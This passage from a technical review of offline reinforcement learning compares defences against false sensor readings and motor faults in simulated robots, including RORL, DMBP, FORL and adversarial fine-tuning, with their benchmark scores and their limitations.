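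The absence of learned adversaries matters more. Nakanishi and colleagues recount that early defences against observation attacks in online reinforcement learning were not robust enough against stronger attacks, which led researchers to train policies alongside a learned adversary. RORL resembles those early defences in that it searches for the worst-case observation one state at a time. A learned adversary could shrink RORL's lead if much of that lead depends on resisting the action diff attack.

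### Later work with RORL and SAC-N

Other groups have since run RORL. Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, propose a model that cleans observations before they reach the policy. Their code on GitHub (zhyang2226/DMBP) includes reproduced versions of RORL, CQL, BCQ and two other offline methods. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) also tests RORL as one of three policies when observations are shifted by an offset.

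Both works add a further defence to a RORL policy. Neither lists EDAC or SAC-N among its policies, so these runs do not test the 2022 ranking. They do indicate that researchers outside the original group could get RORL to work and considered it a strong enough starting point for studying false readings.

*DR-SAC* (2025) builds a robust method on SAC-N and compares it with SAC-N, CQL and three other methods on HalfCheetah and four tasks outside the walking benchmark. The tests add random noise to the observations or actions, or change the physics. They don't cover RORL, EDAC or adversarial attacks, and random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. In the 2022 experiments, RORL and EDAC-10 scored nearly the same under random noise on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but differed by 5 and 20 points respectively under the mixed-order action diff attack.

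## Other defences and tests beyond small perturbations

RORL trains the policy to react less to false state readings, which works only while the readings stay close to the true state. Another approach is to correct the readings before the policy acts on them.

### Cleaning the observation before the policy acts

A robot's recent states and actions limit what state it can be in now. If a knee was at 20 degrees a moment ago and the policy then applied a small torque, a reading of 35 degrees is probably wrong. Yang and Xu use this constraint in their diffusion model-based predictor (DMBP), a separate network that works with any policy trained offline.

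The network learns from the recorded states and actions. Training takes a recorded state $s$ and adds random noise $\epsilon$ of a known strength:

$$s^{i}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,s+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_i$ falls as the noise level $i$ rises. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$, and solving the equation for $s$ with that prediction gives an estimate of the clean state. Suppose a coordinate of the clean state is 1, $\bar\alpha_i$ is 0.99 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The noisy value is about 1.045. If the network predicts 0.4 for $\epsilon$, the recovered value is about 1.01.

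Diffusion models that generate images start from pure noise. DMBP starts from a reading that is already roughly right, so Yang and Xu limit training to small and medium noise and use only ten noise levels. At each step of an episode, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the sensor reading and treat it as a state partway through the noising process.
2. Predict the noise in it from the reading itself, the last action and DMBP's own estimates of the four preceding states.
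3. Remove part of that noise and predict again, for up to ten rounds.
4. Run 50 of these chains in parallel with different random draws, and average the results.
5. Give the average to the policy, and store it as part of the history for the next step.

The last step is risky because an error in one estimate becomes part of the input to the next. Training only on true histories doesn't prepare the network for inputs that contain its own errors. Yang and Xu therefore train the network on several consecutive steps at once. The first prediction uses the recorded history, and later ones use states the network reconstructed itself. On hopper-expert, errors accumulated severely with one-step training and much less with six-step training. Longer sequences made little further difference.

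### How DMBP compares with RORL

Yang and Xu tested five offline methods, including CQL and RORL, with and without DMBP. They used the expert and medium-replay datasets for each of the three walking robots. The table shows their scores averaged over these six datasets.

| Disturbance | CQL | CQL with DMBP | RORL | RORL with DMBP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 89 | – | 97 | – |
| Uniform random noise | 62 | 82 | 69 | 83 |
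| Action diff | 30 | 74 | 45 | 75 |
| Min Q | 57 | 72 | 66 | 79 |

In these tests, cleaning an unsmoothed CQL policy's readings with DMBP protects it better than RORL's training protects RORL. Under the action diff attack, CQL with DMBP scores 29 points more than RORL alone. Without DMBP, RORL leads CQL by 15 points under this attack, but the lead almost disappears when both policies use DMBP.

The averages combine very different results across datasets. On walker2d-medium-replay, RORL without DMBP scores 81.9 under action diff, slightly more than CQL with DMBP. On halfcheetah-expert it scores only 14.1, and DMBP raises this to 54.3. On hopper-expert, however, DMBP lowers RORL's score under min Q from 79.8 to 59.4, although both scores vary widely between checkpoints.

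DMBP works best when the data are varied. On the medium-replay datasets, RORL with DMBP always stays within 9 points of its clean score. On halfcheetah-expert, random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05 lowers its score from 108.5 to 55.7. The network probably learns too little from a narrow dataset about how the robot moves outside its usual gait.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RORL, because Yang and Xu measure noise in physical units rather than standard deviations. A shift of 0.05 corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.17$ for a knee angle with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians, but to $\varepsilon=0.0125$ for an angular velocity with a standard deviation of 4 radians per second. RORL trained on perturbation boxes of a different shape. Its boxes were probably also much smaller, since Yang and Xu used each method's suggested settings, and RORL's benchmark settings allow perturbations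 of at most 0.01.

The attacks are also weaker than those in the RORL experiments. The attacker samples 20 false readings and, against DMBP, cleans each one and keeps the one that then does the most damage. This rightly takes the defence into account, but 20 samples are too few for a good search, and Yang and Xu did not use gradients. Their min Q formula also rates the action in the false state instead of the true one, which is the weaker version that Zhang and colleagues had corrected. That may be why min Q does less damage than action diff here, whereas it did more in the 2022 tests of RORL.

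### Missing sensors and clean starts

DMBP can also fill in coordinates that a broken sensor no longer reports. For this task, it starts from pure noise and runs 100 denoising steps. At each step, it takes the working coordinates from the sensors, with noise added to match the current level, and the missing ones from the model. It repeats parts of the process so that the two sets of coordinates are consistent with each other.

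Yang and Xu removed between one and five state coordinates, out of 11 for Hopper and 17 for the other two robots. Policies without DMBP received a zero in place of each missing value. With DMBP, policies trained on medium-replay data lost little performance. Smoothing within a small box cannot be expected to handle this fault, because zero can be far from the true value. For example, if a joint angle is normally around −0.9 radians with a standard deviation of 0.3, a reading of zero is off by three standard deviations.

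However, the derivation of DMBP's training loss assumes that the first state of an episode is known exactly, and the tests with missing coordinates hide them only from the second step onward. *ADG* (2025), which repairs corrupted datasets, points out that DMBP can handle errors at test time but not in its training data.

### Sensor errors that persist

A badly calibrated sensor may be wrong by the same amount all day. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* models this error as an offset $b$ that stays constant during an episode and changes between episodes, so the policy observes $o_t=s_t+b$. Its experiments take the offsets from real time series and apply them mainly to mazes, where the policy receives the wrong position.

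Recent readings show no sudden jump that would reveal the offset, but the changes between readings are correct because the offset cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next. The method, FORL, trains a diffusion model to propose true states from only recent changes and actions. If a robot moves north for three steps and then stops while still pushing north, it must be directly south of a wall. A maze has several such places, so the model proposes several candidates.

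FORL chooses between them by forecasting the offset from its past values, which it assumes become known after each block of episodes. The forecaster, a pretrained time-series model called Lag-Llama, produces many samples, each of which gives a possible true state. For each coordinate, FORL then picks the forecast value closest to any of the diffusion model's candidates. If the forecast positions for a robot are 2, 3 and 4 metres and the candidates are 1, 3.2 and 7, it picks 3.

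The table gives average scores on a large maze, with offsets from five time series. TD3+BC is an actor-critic method that also imitates the data, and Diffusion-QL generates actions with a diffusion model.

| Policy | No correction | Forecast only | Forecast and DMBP | FORL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TD3+BC | 3.0 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 34.4 |
| Diffusion-QL | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
| RORL | 2.8 | 21.6 | 18.4 | 71.9 |

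RORL's robustness to small errors gives it no advantage against large persistent ones, since it scores as badly as the other two policies when nothing corrects the readings. When FORL corrects them, RORL scores nearly twice as high as the other two. Smoothing may help with the small errors that remain after the correction, or RORL may have learned the maze better. Repeating the comparison without offsets would help separate these explanations.

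DMBP adds little to the forecast here. Across six maze and kitchen tasks with Diffusion-QL, the average score is 11.4 without correction, 26.9 with the forecast, 27.6 with the forecast and DMBP, and 48.8 with FORL. This is probably because DMBP relies on its own history. If its first estimate puts the robot in the wrong part of the maze, later readings agree with that estimate and don't correct it until the robot meets a wall where the estimate implies open floor.

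FORL still helps when past offsets stay unknown. The diffusion model alone improved on the uncorrected policy by 151 per cent, about as much as the methods that used the forecasts. But FORL assumes the error is added to the true state, and no attacker chose the offsets in these tests. An attacker who knew the maze could pick an offset that makes one corridor look like another.

### Choosing an action that suits every possible state

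When the true state remains uncertain, a policy can choose an action that would be acceptable in all the states it might be in. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use this rule:

$$\pi(\hat{s})=\arg\max_a\ \min_{\bar{s}\in B(\hat{s})}Q(\bar{s},a)$$

If the reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, then the true state is within $\varepsilon$ of the reading. The agent computes each action's value in the worst of these states and takes the action whose worst value is highest. In the pillar example, the values might look like this:

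| True position | Steer left | Steer right | Brake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left of the pillar | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Right of the pillar | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Under this rule the agent brakes, an action that RORL's smoothing loss does not specifically favour. However, the agent brakes even when the reading is correct. The worst state it considers can also be as far as $2\varepsilon$ from the true one, which makes it more cautious than necessary.

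Sun and Zheng reduce this caution by tracking which states are still possible. Suppose a car's position reading is 5 metres with an error of at most 1 metre, so the car is between 4 and 6. It then drives forward exactly 2 metres, which puts it between 6 and 8. If the next reading is 8.5, the car must be between 7.5 and 9.5, and only positions from 7.5 to 8 fit both ranges. The uncertainty has shrunk from 2 metres to half a metre. A careful attacker who reports 7 instead would leave it at 2 metres. Sun and Zheng note that building a strong attacker that exploits or manipulates the agent's belief is an open problem.

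For large state spaces, they replace this exact calculation with a recurrent network that predicts a set of possible true states from past readings and actions. For images, they add a diffusion model that cleans the picture. They report much better results than earlier defences under strong attacks, and similar results under weaker ones. Their diffusion version is the DP-DQN agent that did so badly against SHIFT-I, so its strong result against pixel noise did not extend to realistic false images.

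These agents learn online, in an undisturbed environment where they observe the true state. The rule would be harder to use offline because it compares actions across neighbouring states, including actions that nobody took in those states. If no driver in the logs ever braked near the pillar, a pessimistic critic might give braking as low a value as crashing. The published method also handles only a finite set of actions, although Sun and Zheng suggest that its main ideas could extend to actor-critic methods.

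### Recovering from unfamiliar states

Some offline methods prepare the policy for states that are missing from the data. Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2023), in *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, modify Diffusion-QL so that its network has a second output, which must reproduce the state it received. The imitation part of the policy's loss becomes

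$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

where $\lambda$ now weights the reconstruction error. The extra output forces the shared layers to keep information about the state. Ada and colleagues first tried this on a task in which the right actions depend on which quarter of a square the state lies in, with training states from only 0.25 per cent of the square. Without reconstruction, the policy learned which actions occur in the data but ignored the state when choosing between them. With reconstruction, it matched actions to quarters far outside the training region.

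The modified method, SRDP, also did better than Diffusion-QL on a maze dataset with three areas removed, one of them around the goal. SRDP scored 35.0 and Diffusion-QL 13.1, but the standard deviations over five runs were 28.2 and 15.3, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. On the ordinary datasets for the walking robots, their averages were almost the same, at 89.6 and 89.3.

In all these tests, the policy received exact readings of unfamiliar places, which is a different problem from receiving false readings. Reconstruction may work against smoothing, because it rewards the network for preserving every detail of its input, including the error an attacker added.

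State-correction methods, such as SDC, OSR and SCAS, aim to choose actions that lead from an unfamiliar state back to familiar ones. This makes sense when a robot has slipped or been pushed. It is less clearly useful when only the sensor reading is wrong. If the robot is walking normally but its sensors indicate a stumble, correcting for the stumble could make it fall.

### Adversarial training with and without an environment

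*Towards Robust Policy* (Nguyen, Luu and Ton, 2024) uses adversarial examples in training offline methods. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack as a search for readings that move the actor's and critic's outputs away from their normal values. The defence adds the mean squared difference between the normal and attacked outputs to the training loss, which improved robustness to such attacks.

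This defence is in effect another smoothing loss, and it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Symmetric smoothing without extra pessimism made EDAC less robust overall, so this defence is worth testing separately with each offline algorithm.

A dataset also limits what adversarial training can achieve. The algorithm can alter a recorded state and measure how the policy's action changes, but the dataset doesn't include what that action would have led to. An adversary that plans over a whole episode needs this information, which it can get from a simulator or a learned model of the dynamics. However, a learned model may incorrectly predict the failures that the adversary is trying to cause.

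Nakanishi and colleagues train against such a long-run adversary with an off-policy actor-critic method, which can learn from experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. The agent maximises the sum of discounted rewards under perturbed readings and the adversary minimises it, so both can use the same value estimates. This makes better use of each recorded step, but the method is still online, so new experience can correct overestimates. Nakanishi and colleagues describe offline work on disturbed inputs or dynamics as related in spirit but based on different settings and assumptions. Their results therefore don't show how well the method would do on a fixed dataset.

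### Errors in the actions

So far the robot has always carried out the action that the policy chose. Ayabe and colleagues' 2024 tests change this by simulating faulty motors in walking robots. If the policy chooses torque $a_j$ for joint $j$, the motor delivers

$$a'_j=(1+\delta_j)\,a_j$$

With $\delta_j=-0.3$, for example, the motor delivers only 70 per cent of the torque. In the random tests, $\delta$ comes from a uniform distribution. In the adversarial tests, a search called differential evolution looks for the worst $\delta$. It keeps a population of candidate faults, combines them into new ones, runs the policy with each, and keeps a new candidate if it lowers the average reward. Unlike action diff and min Q, this attack measures the damage over whole episodes, which requires a simulator.

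Ayabe and colleagues tested three offline methods, BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL, and found them more vulnerable to these faults than policies trained online. Their vulnerability depended on how many states and actions the dataset covered. Training on datasets with perturbed actions did not help significantly.

RORL was not among the methods tested, so the tests do not directly measure how well it would perform, but they do show why its protection may not carry over to weak motors. Smoothing helps when a reading is wrong because it encourages the policy to act much as it would have with the right reading. With a weak motor, the policy reads the true state but has to choose a different action from usual. If the motor delivers 70 per cent of the commanded torque, the policy must command about 1.43 to get a torque of 1. A method that stays close to the data cannot do this if the recorded actions never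 exceed 1.1.

*Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) turns this into a formal condition. If compensating for a fault requires actions farther from the recorded behaviour than a method allows, the method cannot be expected to learn the compensation from clean data alone. The condition follows almost directly from its assumptions, and it doesn't rule out success when the dataset already contains suitable actions. It also doesn't strictly apply to RORL, which sets no such limit on the walking tasks. But RORL lowers the values of actions for which its critics give differing estimates, and these probably include unusually large torques.

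Their remedy is to train a policy offline with TD3+BC, use differential evolution to find faults that damage it, and then fine-tune it online with those faults present in some of the episodes. During fine-tuning, they drop the term that keeps the policy close to the data. The fine-tuned policies were more robust than policies trained only offline or only online.

Raising the share of faulty episodes on a fixed schedule hurt performance in fault-free conditions. Adjusting the share to the policy's recent performance reduced this loss. Policies were most robust when tested on the same kind of fault used in fine-tuning. So even among action errors, fine-tuning with random faults and fine-tuning with adversarial faults are not full substitutes for each other.

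### What each defence requires

The defences make different demands on their users, and researchers have tested them against attacks of very different strength.

| Defence | Training data | Extra work per action | Error it is built for | Strongest test described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | clean dataset | none | small shift in every coordinate | single-step attacks with gradients |
| DMBP | clean dataset | up to 10 rounds on 50 chains | noise or missing values after a known start | single-step attacks, 20 samples |
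| FORL | clean dataset, preferably past offsets | sampling and matching of candidate states | additive offset | offsets from real time series |
| Belief-based pessimism | online experience with true states | worst case over possible states | shift of known maximum size | realistic false images |
| SRDP | clean dataset | none beyond the diffusion policy's own sampling | unfamiliar but correctly read states | maze with data removed |
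| Adversarial fine-tuning | clean dataset and online experience | none | motor faults like those in training | worst fault found by search |

For a user with only a dataset, this leaves RORL, DMBP, SRDP and a version of FORL without past offsets. RORL takes the least computation to run, because all its extra computation happens during training. DMBP can need 500 noise predictions for a single action, made in ten successive rounds of 50 parallel predictions. Ada and colleagues measured 8.3 milliseconds per action for SRDP on a powerful graphics card. A controller that acts 100 times a second has only 10 milliseconds per action for everything, and a small robot may not carry such a card.

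DMBP and FORL can each be used with a policy trained by RORL, and the scores suggest that this is often worthwhile. But both depend on past readings, which gives an attacker a new way to cause harm. With RORL alone, a false reading does harm through the action it causes, but with DMBP it also distorts later state estimates. An attacker could therefore move the estimated state away from the true one over many steps, with changes too small to look suspicious. Yang and Xu's attacks do not test for this because each false reading is chosen for its immediate effect. The learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues, trained in simulation against RORL and DMBP together, would be a much harder test.
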